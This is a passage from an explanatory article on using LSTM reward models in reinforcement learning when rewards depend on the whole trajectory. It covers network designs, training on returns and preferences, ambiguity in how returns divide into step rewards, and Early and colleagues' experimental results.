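In that case the cap has to act on the cell itself. The gates receive the previous output h, so a strong negative weight from h to the input gate can close the gate once h reaches about 0.76. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber describe a similar solution to a task about the order of two symbols, where a cell's input gate closes after the cell stores the first symbol. The gate closes gradually, so the charge would rise more slowly as it approached 1, then slowly go slightly past it.

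### The argument for an LSTM

The formula for a history-dependent return contains a hidden state and a rule for updating it. An LSTM has both, since it carries a vector from step to step and uses gates to change it. This is why Early and colleagues chose LSTMs as reward models over attention and graph networks, which pass information between steps but carry no hidden state forward in time.

This is a reasonable starting point, but it applies equally to any recurrent network. It also doesn't guarantee that training will teach the network to remember the right information, or rule out that a different kind of network could predict the same rewards. Early and colleagues compared their LSTMs only with a network without memory, so their results are good evidence that these tasks need memory, but not that an LSTM is the best way to provide it.

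The closest alternative is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues put forward in 2014 and which Wikipedia's article *Long short-term memory* describes as a simplified variant of the LSTM. A GRU has no separate cell. It updates h directly, with one gate u that does the work of both the forget and input gates:

hₜ₊₁ = (1 − uₜ)hₜ + uₜgₜ

A second gate controls how much of the old h goes into the candidate g. A GRU can reproduce the hand-built Key cell exactly, because that cell's forget and input gates always add up to 1. Each new h is a weighted average of the old h and a candidate between −1 and 1, so h stays in that range. In the Charger task, a GRU can therefore represent a capped charge if it is scaled to fit, but not a total that keeps growing.

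In return, a GRU has fewer weights than an LSTM. With 32 input features and two hidden numbers, as in Early and colleagues' models for the Key and Charger tasks, an LSTM layer has 280 weights, a GRU layer 210 and a plain recurrent layer 70. The saving hardly matters at this size, so the choice depends mostly on which predicts the labels better.

Like any recurrent network, an LSTM can also process trajectories of any length, because it applies the same weights at every step. But it may still predict the wrong rewards for trajectories longer than those it was trained on. Suppose training on 100-step episodes produces a forget gate of 0.993. At least about half of the key signal then survives to the end of each episode, so the reward layer can predict every reward correctly by learning that any signal above 30% of its original strength means the agent has the key. In a 500-step episode, however,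 the signal can fall to about 3%, and the model stops rewarding an agent that has the key. A designer who plans to use longer episodes should therefore test the model on them first.

An LSTM also updates its summary as the trajectory unfolds. The work per step is the same at step 10 as at step 10,000, and the network doesn't have to store earlier steps. Plain recurrent networks and GRUs have the same advantages. The memory saving applies only when the model is in use, because ordinary training stores the values from every step to trace errors back. A running summary also allows a new prediction after each step. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses these predictions to trace a late reward to the steps responsible for it.

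Perhaps the most attractive feature of an LSTM is that nobody has to list the relevant events in advance. With the temporal formulas of Bacchus and colleagues, the designer must already know that the key matters. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber make a similar comparison with finite automata, which need a fixed number of states from the start.

However, designers usually still need some prior knowledge to choose the inputs and the number of cells, and to make sure the training data includes the relevant events. Early and colleagues gave their models two hidden numbers because they knew that two were enough. They also had to know about the key to filter the randomly generated trajectories for the Key task, because they set separate limits on trajectories without the key, those with the key but no treasure, and those that reached the treasure with the key.

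Finally, the agent can receive the same vector that the reward model uses, which gives it the information missing from its own state. Any recurrent network can provide this vector. But if an LSTM's output gate closes, h drops to 0 while the cell still records that the agent has the key, so an agent that receives only h can't tell. A GRU avoids this problem because it carries only h.

Most of this argument therefore supports recurrent networks in general. The more specific reason to use an LSTM is that its gates make long memories much easier to learn, though this also applies to GRUs, which have gates too.

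### Where the memory fails

The vector may be too small. For example, if the gymnastics judge penalises repeated elements and there are 20 possible elements, the model has to remember which of them the gymnast has already performed, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Two cells could hold this in principle if each could store 1,024 distinct levels, but the gates would have to change one binary digit of a number without changing the others. Twenty cells with one bit each would be far easier to learn. A model that is too small has to summarise some histories identically even though the evaluator treats them differently, however many labels it is trained on.

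Very long gaps are also a problem, although Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that LSTMs can handle fairly long ones. In one of their tests, the network had to remember an early symbol through a stretch of random distracting symbols. When the minimum gap grew from about 50 steps to about 1,000 and the variety of distractors grew with it, the number of training sequences the network needed rose only from 30,000 to 49,000. When the gap was about 1,000 but the same 50 distractors kept recurring, it needed 203,000.

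The LSTM's inventors chose these artificial tasks to show what it could do, but the gaps in them are longer than any episode in Early and colleagues' experiments. Over much longer stretches, even a very good gate leaks. The hand-built Key cell would keep only about 1% of its value after 100,000 steps, which is less than an hour of video at 30 frames per second.

LSTMs are also weak at exact counting. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) warned that networks trained with gradients struggle to tell whether something happened 99 or 100 steps ago. *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks* (Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber, 2002) showed that an LSTM can learn to distinguish gaps of 49 and 50 steps if its gates also receive the cell's value directly, through "peephole connections".

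A small timing error probably does little harm in most reward models. In the Timer task of Early and colleagues, each step in the treasure zone earns −1 up to step 50 and +1 after that. Their best LSTM spread the change over two steps instead of one, which would have little effect on how an agent should behave.

The hardest case may be a judgement that depends on two events only in combination. Suppose an evaluator approves if the robot has opened the window or turned on the fan but not both, and disapproves otherwise. If each event happens half the time, independently, a model that stores only whether the window was opened predicts no better than one that stores nothing. Learning to store one fact therefore doesn't reduce the training error until the model also stores the other. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber list this as a limitation of their training method, which cut off part of the gradient.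 They expected the full gradient to solve the problem in theory, but saw no significant difference in a few experiments.

Rewards along the way make such rules easier to learn. Early and colleagues tested a push switch that toggles with each press, so its position depends on whether the number of presses so far is odd or even. Each step has a value, and the return is the sum of the values at the steps where the switch is on. On sequences of 10 to 20 steps, their LSTMs learned to predict these returns much better than a model without memory. A model that correctly tracks just the first press already predicts part of the return, so it can improve one press at a time.

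## How is an LSTM reward model trained from labels on whole trajectories?

In the Charger task, an evaluator gives each 100-step episode a single score, such as 33.6, and the reward model has to learn to predict a reward for every step. Early and colleagues had 5,000 of these scores, called returns, but no labels for the half a million individual steps. The labels don't include the hidden state either.

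### Bags of unlabelled items

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem multiple instance learning. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) defines it as learning from sets of items, called bags, where each bag has a single label. Under the usual assumption, a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. *A snapshot on nonstandard supervised learning problems* (2018) gives the example of a drug test that covers several drugs at once. A positive result shows that the person took at least one of them, but not which.

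Early and colleagues pointed out that learning a reward from return labels has the same structure as multiple instance learning. The trajectory is the bag, each step is an item, the return is the bag's label, and the rewards are the items' missing labels. But the return is a sum rather than a yes-or-no label, and the order of the steps matters because an earlier step can change the reward for a later one.

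In some of these problems, single items have no meaningful label. A photograph of a beach contains patches of sand and patches of water, but no patch is a beach by itself. An evaluator's overall impression of a trajectory may be similar. We can always split the score into rewards for single steps, as with the peak-end rule, but there may be no single correct split.

### Four designs

Early and colleagues took one existing LSTM design from this field, developed two more from it, and compared all three with a network without memory. In each design, a few ordinary layers first turn the state and action at step t into a list of features, xₜ. In the LSTM designs, the network then computes a new hidden state hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and xₜ. A last group of layers, written f here, turns its input into a single number. For a trajectory of n steps, numbered from 0 to n − 1, the designs differ as follows:

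| Design | Predicted reward at step t | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | f(xₜ) | Sum of the rewards |
| Embedding-space LSTM | f(hₜ₊₁) − f(hₜ) | f(hₙ) |
| Instance-space LSTM | f(hₜ₊₁) | Sum of the rewards |
| Skip-connection LSTM | f(hₜ₊₁, xₜ) | Sum of the rewards |

The network without memory is the standard reward model.

The embedding-space LSTM reads the whole trajectory and predicts the return from the last hidden state. It comes from *In Defense of LSTMs for Addressing Multiple Instance Learning Problems* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2019). In the Charger task, its hidden state must track both the charge and the treasure collected so far. Returns go up to about 44, but each number in an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1. If one of these numbers represents the return on a linear scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 in it changes the predicted return by 0.44.

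This design doesn't predict any rewards during training, so Early and colleagues recover them afterwards. They apply f to the hidden state after every step and subtract each prediction from the next, with the prediction before the first step set to 0.

The instance-space LSTM applies f after every step during training too, and treats each output as the reward for that step. The return is the sum of these rewards, computed outside the network, so the hidden state no longer has to contain a running total. But f receives only the hidden state, so in the Charger task the hidden state has to contain both the charge and whether the agent is in the treasure zone, even though the current position already determines the latter.

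The skip-connection LSTM fixes this by giving f the current features as well. The hidden state then only needs to contain the charge, not the agent's position. This design had the lowest errors on average in Early and colleagues' tests.

### Why differences between predictions are unreliable

The rewards recovered from an embedding-space LSTM always add up to the predicted return, because the predictions in between cancel out:

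f(h₁) + [f(h₂) − f(h₁)] + [f(h₃) − f(h₂)] = f(h₃)

So a correct return is no evidence that the rewards are correct. Suppose the true rewards in a three-step trajectory are 0, 0 and 10. A network that predicts 0, 0 and 10 after the three steps recovers them exactly, while one that predicts 25, −7 and 10 gives rewards of 25, −32 and 17. Both have the same training error, because training compares only the last prediction with the label.

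The early predictions can easily be wrong if every training trajectory has the same length. With 100-step episodes, f is trained only on hidden states from step 100, and those from step 30 may be quite different. In the Timer task, where every true reward is −1, 0 or 1, the recovered rewards had a mean squared error of about 102, compared with 0.26 for the instance-space LSTM.

The hidden state may still contain the right information. Wang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of LSTMs as they read bags of handwritten digits, and saw a clear change whenever a digit that affected the bag's label appeared. The problem is therefore probably f, which was not trained on the earlier states. Training on trajectories of different lengths should help, because f would then learn to interpret hidden states at many steps. Another solution is to train a return prediction at every step, as RUDDER does.

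### Training on return labels

With return labels, training minimises the squared error of the predicted return, added up over all trajectories:

loss = Σ (G(τ) − predicted return of τ)²

In the designs that sum rewards, an error in the predicted return affects every predicted reward equally. If the model predicts 30 for a trajectory with a return of 35, the error signal pushes all hundred rewards up by the same amount. The model can only learn which steps to credit by comparing trajectories. Steps in the middle of the square appear in trajectories with high and low returns, so the pushes on their rewards roughly cancel out. Steps in the treasure zone with a high charge appear mostly in trajectories with high returns, so their rewards go up overall.

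Summing the rewards also makes it easier to learn what to remember. Suppose the agent collects the key at step 20 and reaches the treasure at step 30. In an instance-space LSTM, the error signal enters the network at every step, so the signal from step 30 passes back through only about ten updates to reach step 20, when the network should have stored the key. In an embedding-space LSTM, the signal enters after step 100 and passes back through about eighty updates. With a forget gate of 0.9, about 35% of the signal remains after ten updates, but only 0.02% after eighty.

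Su, Vandyke and colleagues used the same loss for spoken dialogue systems in 2015, seven years before Early and colleagues, who don't cite them. Their paper, *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, trained networks on simulated conversations in which a system helps someone find a restaurant in Cambridge. The system lost 1 point per turn and earned 20 points at the end if the conversation succeeded. Each network produced one number per turn, as in the instance-space design, and training minimised the squared difference between the sum of these numbers and the conversation's return. The two gated networks, an LSTM and a GRU, predicted returns slightly better than a plain recurrent network in most cases.

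The same group also used an early form of the embedding-space design in *Learning from Real Users* (2015). A plain recurrent network reads the whole conversation and makes a single prediction of the return from its last hidden layer. After training on 18,000 conversations, its predictions were typically within about 3 points of the true returns on test conversations with similar levels of speech-recognition error.

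Su and colleagues, however, kept the agent's ordinary reward and added a bonus based on how much the network's output changed from one turn to the next, rather than using the numbers for each turn as rewards. Such bonuses can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. In Early and colleagues' work, the model's output is the agent's only reward, so mistakes in it are more serious.

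One such mistake is to predict some rewards too low and offset them by predicting others too high. Early and colleagues saw this in their Lunar Lander task, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. No reward in this task is negative, but many of their models predicted negative rewards and compensated with positive ones that were too large. These models also predicted returns badly, and some never improved.

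Early and colleagues changed the last layer so that it shrank any negative output to a millionth of its size. This helped immediately, but the models still predicted some negative rewards, and the models that got stuck tended to predict more of them. Early and colleagues therefore reported results only for the best five of the ten models of each design. If the layer instead set every negative output to 0, a new network that happened to produce only negative values would have no gradient and couldn't learn. Limiting rewards to a fixed range avoids this problem, but the designer has to know the largest possible reward.

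### Training on preferences

Preference labels need a different loss, but the network can stay the same. The LSTM reads each of the two trajectories separately, starting from the same hidden state, and adds up its predicted rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between the two sums into a probability P that the evaluator prefers τ₁:

P = σ(Σ rewards in τ₁ − Σ rewards in τ₂)

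loss = −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

Here y is 1 if the evaluator chose τ₁, 0 if they chose τ₂, and 0.5 if they called it a tie. If the predicted returns are 3 and 1, P is 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the evaluator chose τ₁ and 2.13 if they chose τ₂. Training pushes every reward in the chosen trajectory up and every reward in the other one down, and it pushes harder when the model gave the evaluator's choice a lower probability.

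In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this loss to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. For the games, they gave their reward models only the last four frames, but they suggested in a footnote that a recurrent network could handle rewards that depend on everything seen so far. Early and colleagues worked only with return labels and left preferences to later research. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained an LSTM reward model on real human preferences to compare with their attention-based model. Since then, according to *PrefMoE* (2026), researchers who want to model history have mostly used transformers, which are built on attention.

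Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless mistakes by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. Without this change, one careless label can have a large effect. If the model scores τ₁ 6 higher than τ₂ and the evaluator clicks on τ₂ by accident, the loss is 6.0 without the change and about 3.0 with it. The change matters at least as much for an LSTM as for a model without memory, because an LSTM can fit an accidental click with a spurious pattern in more ways.

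Preferences contain less information than returns. Adding 5 to the return of every trajectory doesn't change the preference probabilities, so preferences don't determine the overall level of the rewards. If all segments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward makes no difference either. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. The choice of level doesn't matter when all episodes have the same length. But if the agent can end an episode early, it has a reason to stop when most rewards are negative and to keep going when most are positive.

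### What the labels leave open

Even with perfect return labels for every possible trajectory, there is more than one way to divide each return among the steps. Let φ be any function of the hidden state, and change every reward as follows:

new reward = old reward + φ(hₜ₊₁) − φ(hₜ)

In the sum of the new rewards, each value of φ in the middle of the trajectory appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and the return changes only by φ(hₙ) − φ(h₀). If φ has the same value at the start and end of every trajectory, no return changes.

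For example, suppose an episode has three steps, and the agent earns 10 if it picks up a key, walks to a chest and opens it. Opening the chest without the key earns nothing. The hidden state records whether the agent has the key and how many steps are left. Let φ be 4 while the agent has the key and there are steps left, and 0 otherwise:

| Trajectory | Old rewards | φ at the start and after each step | New rewards | Return |
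|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, walk, open chest | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 4, 0, 6 | 10 |
| Key, walk, miss chest | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 4, 0, −4 | 0 |
| No key, walk, open chest | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Under the old rewards, the agent is rewarded only for opening the chest. Under the new ones, it gets 4 for picking up the key and loses that 4 if it doesn't open the chest. The two versions fit equally well, whether the labels are returns or preferences between whole trajectories.

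This example works only because the hidden state includes the number of steps left. If it recorded only the key, φ would need the same value with and without the key, because some episodes end with it and others don't. The change would then not affect any reward. But an LSTM with spare capacity can easily learn to track time or other details, and each added detail allows more choices of φ.

Two models that fit perfect return labels exactly give every trajectory the same return, and their rewards can differ only by a change of this kind. Let φ be the difference between their running totals of predicted reward at each point in a trajectory. It is 0 at the start, because neither model has predicted any reward yet, and 0 at the end, because the returns are equal. At each step, φ changes by the difference between the two predicted rewards.

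In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for Markovian rewards, where φ can depend only on the state. They also had to allow for steps that the agent can never reach, because rewards there don't affect any return. When the model has memory, labels on whole trajectories determine the step rewards less tightly, because φ can depend on anything in the history.

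Comparing segments can settle some of these questions. For example, an evaluator could compare the first two steps of an episode with the key to the first two of an episode without it. The old rewards add up to 0 in both segments, so each has a 50% chance of being preferred. Under the new rewards, the total for the segment with the key is 4 higher, which gives it a 98% chance. Skalse and colleagues showed that comparisons between segments of every length, including single steps, completely determine a Markovian reward for all steps that can occur. This requires unlimited data and an evaluator who makes mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

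It also requires the evaluator to judge a segment only by the rewards inside it. *SP3O* (2026) points out that most research on preferences still assumes this, but people may also prefer a segment because it ends in a good position. Someone who knows about the chest would probably choose the segment in which the agent picks up the key. A model trained on such choices would learn something like the new rewards, even if the evaluator cares only about the treasure.

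### When the agent discounts later rewards

If the agent maximises the plain sum of rewards, the same behaviour is best whichever version the model learns, because every trajectory has the same return in both. The new rewards may be easier to learn from, because the agent gets a signal as soon as it picks up the key.

But most agents discount later rewards, and then the timing matters. Suppose the agent in the example could instead take a coin at the first step, which earns 8 and leaves no time for the chest. The best choice by plain return is to fetch the key, which earns 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the key route depends on φ:

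| Value of φ while the agent has the key | Rewards on the key route | Plain return | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 8.10 |
| 4 | 4, 0, 6 | 10 | 8.86 |
| −4 | −4, 0, 14 | 10 | 7.34 |

The coin is worth 8 either way. An agent that learns from either of the first two versions fetches the key, but one that learns from the last version takes the coin.

In a discounted sum, terms of the form γφ(hₜ₊₁) − φ(hₜ) cancel out. The model's terms are φ(hₜ₊₁) − φ(hₜ), without the γ, so an extra (1 − γ)φ(hₜ₊₁) is left over at each step, as if the agent received a small reward or penalty for being in that hidden state. In the example with φ = 4, this is 0.4 at each of the first two steps, which after discounting adds up to 0.76, the difference between 8.86 and 8.10.

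Early and colleagues trained their models on plain sums but their agents with a discount factor of 0.99. With this factor, the leftover reward is only 1% of φ per step, so φ has to be large, or last for many steps, to change the agent's behaviour. Discounting can also change the best plan when the model's rewards are exactly right. In the Charger task with six steps of travelling, it reduces the best number of charging steps from 47 to 41, which lowers the plain return by less than 2%.

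A designer can avoid the mismatch by discounting in the reward model too, as Hwang and colleagues do by putting the discounted sum of rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula. Any ambiguity the labels leave in the rewards then doesn't affect which behavior is best for an agent with the same discount factor. But this assumes that evaluators care less about later events, and the research on endings suggests that they often care more. When episodes have a fixed length, it may be better to train the agent without discounting, although this can make learning less stable.

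### Segments that begin in the middle of an episode

So far, every trajectory has started from the same hidden state, h₀. Preference datasets often contain short segments instead. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, which generally began in different states. If a clip from the Key task begins with the agent in the treasure zone, the correct initial hidden state depends on whether the agent had already collected the key.

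Researchers face the same problem when they train recurrent agents on pieces of stored experience. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) lists four solutions, which Kapturowski and colleagues had compared a year earlier:

| Method | Where the starting hidden state comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero start | The network starts as if the episode had just begun | It ignores everything that happened before |
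| Whole episode | The network reads the episode from the beginning | It is slow for long episodes |
| Stored state | The program saves the hidden state when it collects the data | The saved state goes out of date as the weights change |
| Burn-in | The network reads some of the steps just before the segment | It misses anything earlier |

Kapturowski and colleagues recommended combining stored states with burn-in. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that trying to correct out-of-date states with the gradient made little difference.

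For a reward model, reading the whole episode is usually the best choice if the program has recorded it. The extra time matters less than it would for an agent, because the segments a reward model processes are typically far fewer than the experiences an agent stores. The LSTM reads from the first step of the episode, but the loss includes only the rewards inside the segment.

The error signal should still reach the earlier steps. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) describes a form of burn-in that blocks the signal from those steps to save computation. In the Key task, the network could then learn to store the fact that a key was collected only from clips that show both the key being collected and the treasure zone, not from clips that start after the key is collected.

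If the earlier steps weren't recorded, the designer can train one starting vector for all segments. According to *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), this is difficult for agents whose training cuts off the gradient before it reaches the start. A reward model that reads a short segment in full doesn't have this problem. But a single vector can represent only an average past, such as a 50% chance that the agent has the key.

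Kim and colleagues train their attention model on segments of a fixed length, and when it later scores an agent, they give it only a window of recent steps of the same length. The same method would work with an LSTM whose state is reset for each window. The model is then used on sequences of the same length as those it was trained on, but it can't use anything from before the window. With a window of 50 steps, an agent that collected the key at step 20 would stop earning a reward for the treasure at step 70.

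None of these methods helps if the evaluator didn't see the earlier steps. Someone who watches a two-second clip of an agent in the treasure zone has to guess whether it has the key, and the label reflects that guess. Even if the LSTM received the full episode, it would learn to ignore the key, because whether the agent had it didn't influence the label. To teach the model that the key matters, the designer has to show evaluators the episode from the beginning, or at least tell them what happened before the clip.

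## How does an agent learn from a reward with memory, and how well has it worked?

In the Key task, a good LSTM reward model gives an agent in the treasure zone a reward of 1 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't. But the agent's own state contains only its position. Even with a perfect reward model, that state doesn't include whether the agent has the key, which it needs to choose its actions.

### Why the correct reward isn't enough

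An agent in the middle of the square, at (0.5, 0.5), should move down towards the key zone if it doesn't have the key, and up towards the treasure if it does. A policy that maps each position to one action can't do both. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that the best policy may depend on history if the reward depends on the whole trajectory.

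The agent can avoid the conflict in the Key task by choosing its route. Episodes start on the left or right of the square, so the agent could go down the side, cross to the key zone and then go up the middle. No position on this route needs two different actions, but ordinary learning methods are unlikely to find it.

For the Key task, Early and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action in each state. It learns by moving its estimate towards

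reward now + γ × (highest estimated value in the next state)

Collecting the key earns no immediate reward, so the agent has a reason to collect it only if doing so raises the estimated value of the next state. But if the state is just a position, that estimate is the same with or without the key, and a detour to the key zone seems to waste time. If the agent had the key in half of its past visits to the treasure, it expects a reward of about 0.5 per step there and goes straight to the treasure. Without the key, it earns nothing, and the estimate falls until the agent happens to pick up the key again.

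### The loop

Early and colleagues solved this by using the reward model for two jobs: to compute the reward, and to give the agent the missing information. The loop works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the program resets the environment and sets the LSTM's hidden state to h₀.
2. The environment produces a state sₜ, and the LSTM updates its hidden state from hₜ to hₜ₊₁.
3. The program appends hₜ₊₁ to sₜ, and the agent chooses an action based on both.
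4. The reward model computes the reward for this step, and the agent learns from it.
5. The environment moves to its next state, and the program returns to step 2.

If the LSTM's hidden state has two numbers, the agent in the Key task receives four numbers instead of two. Being in the middle of the square with the key is then a different state from being there without it, so the two states can have different values and best actions.

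Step 2 can come before the agent acts because, in these tasks, the true hidden state never depends on the action the agent is about to choose. If it did, the agent would have to act on hₜ before the LSTM updates.

The predicted reward depends only on the current state, the action and the hidden state, so it is Markovian from the agent's point of view, even if the LSTM has learned to store the wrong information. Any standard learning algorithm therefore works without changes. Early and colleagues put the LSTM in a software wrapper around the environment. They used a DQN for the four navigation tasks and Soft Actor-Critic for Lunar Lander, where the actions are continuous. The agent never needs predicted returns.

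One practical cost is that the agent still needs the LSTM after training, because its policy takes the hidden state as an input.

### Giving the agent its own memory

Alternatively, the agent can have its own recurrent network and learn what to remember. The designer can then discard the reward model after training. The agent can also remember things that affect what happens next but not the reward, such as whether a door it passed earlier was locked. Training a reward model only to predict returns does not encourage it to store this information.

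However, the agent then has to learn for itself what to remember, using rewards it collects by trial and error. In the Key task, it has to discover that an event that earned no reward made a later reward possible, which the reward model has already learned from thousands of labelled trajectories.

Replay buffers cause another difficulty. Many agents store past steps in a buffer and train on random samples from it, but the stored hidden states go out of date as the agent's network changes. The usual remedy is again burn-in. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) reports good results with much longer burn-in and shorter training sequences than in the original method. But burn-in takes computing time, and *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* notes that much of this time goes to processing observations the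 agent doesn't learn from.

This problem doesn't arise once the reward model stops changing, because the same trajectory then always produces the same hidden states. The program can store them once and treat them like any other part of the state.

An agent can also combine the two approaches by receiving the reward model's hidden state and using its own memory for everything else.

### What breaks when the reward model changes

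Early and colleagues trained each reward model only once. Many designers instead collect new labels as the agent improves and retrain the reward model several times, so the replay buffer holds rewards from different versions of the model. This is simple to fix for a model without memory. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), which trains traffic-signal agents on a language model's preferences, recomputes every stored reward whenever the reward model changes.

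With an LSTM, this isn't enough, because the hidden states stored as part of the agent's state are also out of date. To recompute them, the program has to run the new LSTM through every stored episode from the beginning, so the buffer must keep whole episodes in order. This would take little computation in the navigation tasks, where 400 episodes of 100 steps make only 40,000 steps. It would take much more with video and a large network.

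Even then, the agent's policy may be wrong. Suppose the first number in the old reward model's hidden state is 0.76 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't. The labels don't determine how the model represents the key, so after retraining it might use −0.76, or the second number instead. The policy has learned to go to the treasure when the first number is 0.76, so the agent may now ignore the key it is carrying. Starting the new reward model from the old one's weights should make such changes smaller, but doesn't rule them out.

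The problem also affects agents that don't store old experience for long. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* describes an agent with its own recurrent network. Its hidden states start to go out of date after the first update, so the agent recomputes them before each pass through a fresh batch of data.

The simplest solution is to train a new agent after each change to the reward model. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) did this in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starting each new agent from the same network, which they had trained to imitate people.

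### How well the models predicted rewards

Early and colleagues ran the first direct test of the whole method on history-dependent rewards. Besides Timer, Key, Charger and Lunar Lander, they used a task called Moving, where the treasure zone slides left and right by 0.02 per step. The model has to infer the treasure's position from the elapsed time.

For each navigation task, Early and colleagues collected 5,000 trajectories of random actions, filtered to cover a wide range of outcomes. A hand-written reward function, called the oracle, supplied the returns. Random actions would almost never land a spacecraft, so the 9,762 Lunar Lander trajectories came from agents trained on the oracle's reward. A designer working with a real evaluator instead of an oracle wouldn't have such agents. Every LSTM had a hidden state of two numbers, and each design was trained ten times.

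These are the mean squared errors in the predicted returns on test trajectories:

| Design | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |

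The Lunar Lander figures are for returns divided by 100, so they aren't comparable with the others. In the Timer task, an error of 130.8 means the model without memory was typically off by about 11 points, compared with 0.8 for the skip-connection LSTM. Memory clearly helped in every task, though the Moving task remained difficult.

The errors in the rewards for single steps are less impressive:

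| Design | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

On Timer, the skip-connection LSTM's error is about a third of that of the model without memory for single steps, and about 1/200 for returns. The instance-space LSTM does slightly worse than the model without memory on Timer and about the same on Moving. On Lunar Lander, the difference between the skip-connection LSTM and the model without memory is far smaller than the variation between training runs.

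This is partly because small errors add up. Suppose a model without memory predicts 0.8 for every step in the treasure zone, and an agent with the key spends 40 of its 100 steps there. Each prediction is 0.2 too low, so the mean squared error per step is 0.016. But the predicted return is 8 too low, which gives a squared error of 64.

This doesn't explain the Lunar Lander results, where the LSTM predicted returns much better but single rewards no better. There, the model has to divide each return among up to 500 steps, and the labels alone don't determine how to divide it.

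The Lunar Lander figures also leave out the worse half of the models, most of which got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, hardly better than the 2.297 without memory. Early and colleagues chose which models to keep by their errors for single rewards, which a designer with only human labels couldn't do because the true rewards are unknown. The designer could still spot most of the stuck models from their errors on returns, but should expect to train several models to get a good one.

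### How well the agents did

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the LSTMs' rewards and used the oracle to score the agents' behaviour. They compared these agents with others that received the oracle's reward, with or without the true hidden state.

Agents that received the correct reward but no hidden state did badly, as expected from the Key example. Among the learned models, the skip-connection LSTM produced the best agents. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three LSTM designs learned to land and stay on the pad for the required time. Only those trained with the skip-connection LSTM reliably learned to take off again and hover, which earned up to about 200 points.

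In Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained with the skip-connection LSTM did better than those trained with the oracle's reward and hidden state. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden states are easier for an agent to use, and that some errors in the learned reward are helpful. The oracle gives the same reward everywhere in the hover zone, but the best Lunar Lander model gives more in the upper half, where the spacecraft is less likely to drop out of the zone. It also gives small penalties near the edges of the screen, where episodes end early, and some reward as the spacecraft rises from the pad.

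The scale of the inputs may be another, simpler reason. In Timer and Lunar Lander, the true hidden state is a count that goes up to 100 or 50. In the other three tasks, its values stay between −1 and 1, as an LSTM's outputs always do. Neural networks usually learn better when their inputs have similar sizes, so a raw count next to positions between 0 and 1 may have held the oracle's agents back. Retraining them with the count divided by its maximum would test this.

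In Lunar Lander, some of the learned model's advantage may also come from extra experience. The model had learned from thousands of episodes by agents trained on the oracle, while each of the oracle's agents had only 800 episodes.

Early and colleagues didn't train any agents on the reward model without memory, so the results don't show how much an LSTM improves an agent's behaviour over the standard method. They also didn't test the effects of the LSTM's reward and its hidden state separately, for example by giving agents the learned hidden state with the oracle's reward.

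### Noisy labels

Human evaluators make mistakes, so Early and colleagues also tested the reward models on noisy labels, which they made by swapping the returns of randomly chosen trajectories in up to half of the dataset. The skip-connection LSTM was still the best model in most cases. On nearly every measure, it did better than the model without memory did on perfect labels until at least 30% of its own labels were wrong.

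This is a good result for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over 5,000 labels. But human errors are often systematic. If an evaluator always overrates trajectories with a spectacular ending, an LSTM can learn this bias as part of the reward. People would also give far fewer labels.

### Looking inside the memory

Each hidden state had only two numbers, so Early and colleagues could plot the states from many trajectories as points in two dimensions, coloured by the true situation. For the skip-connection LSTM in the Key task, points with and without the key formed separate groups. In the Timer task, the points followed a curve in order of time, with a gap around step 50, when the treasure's value changes from −1 to +1.

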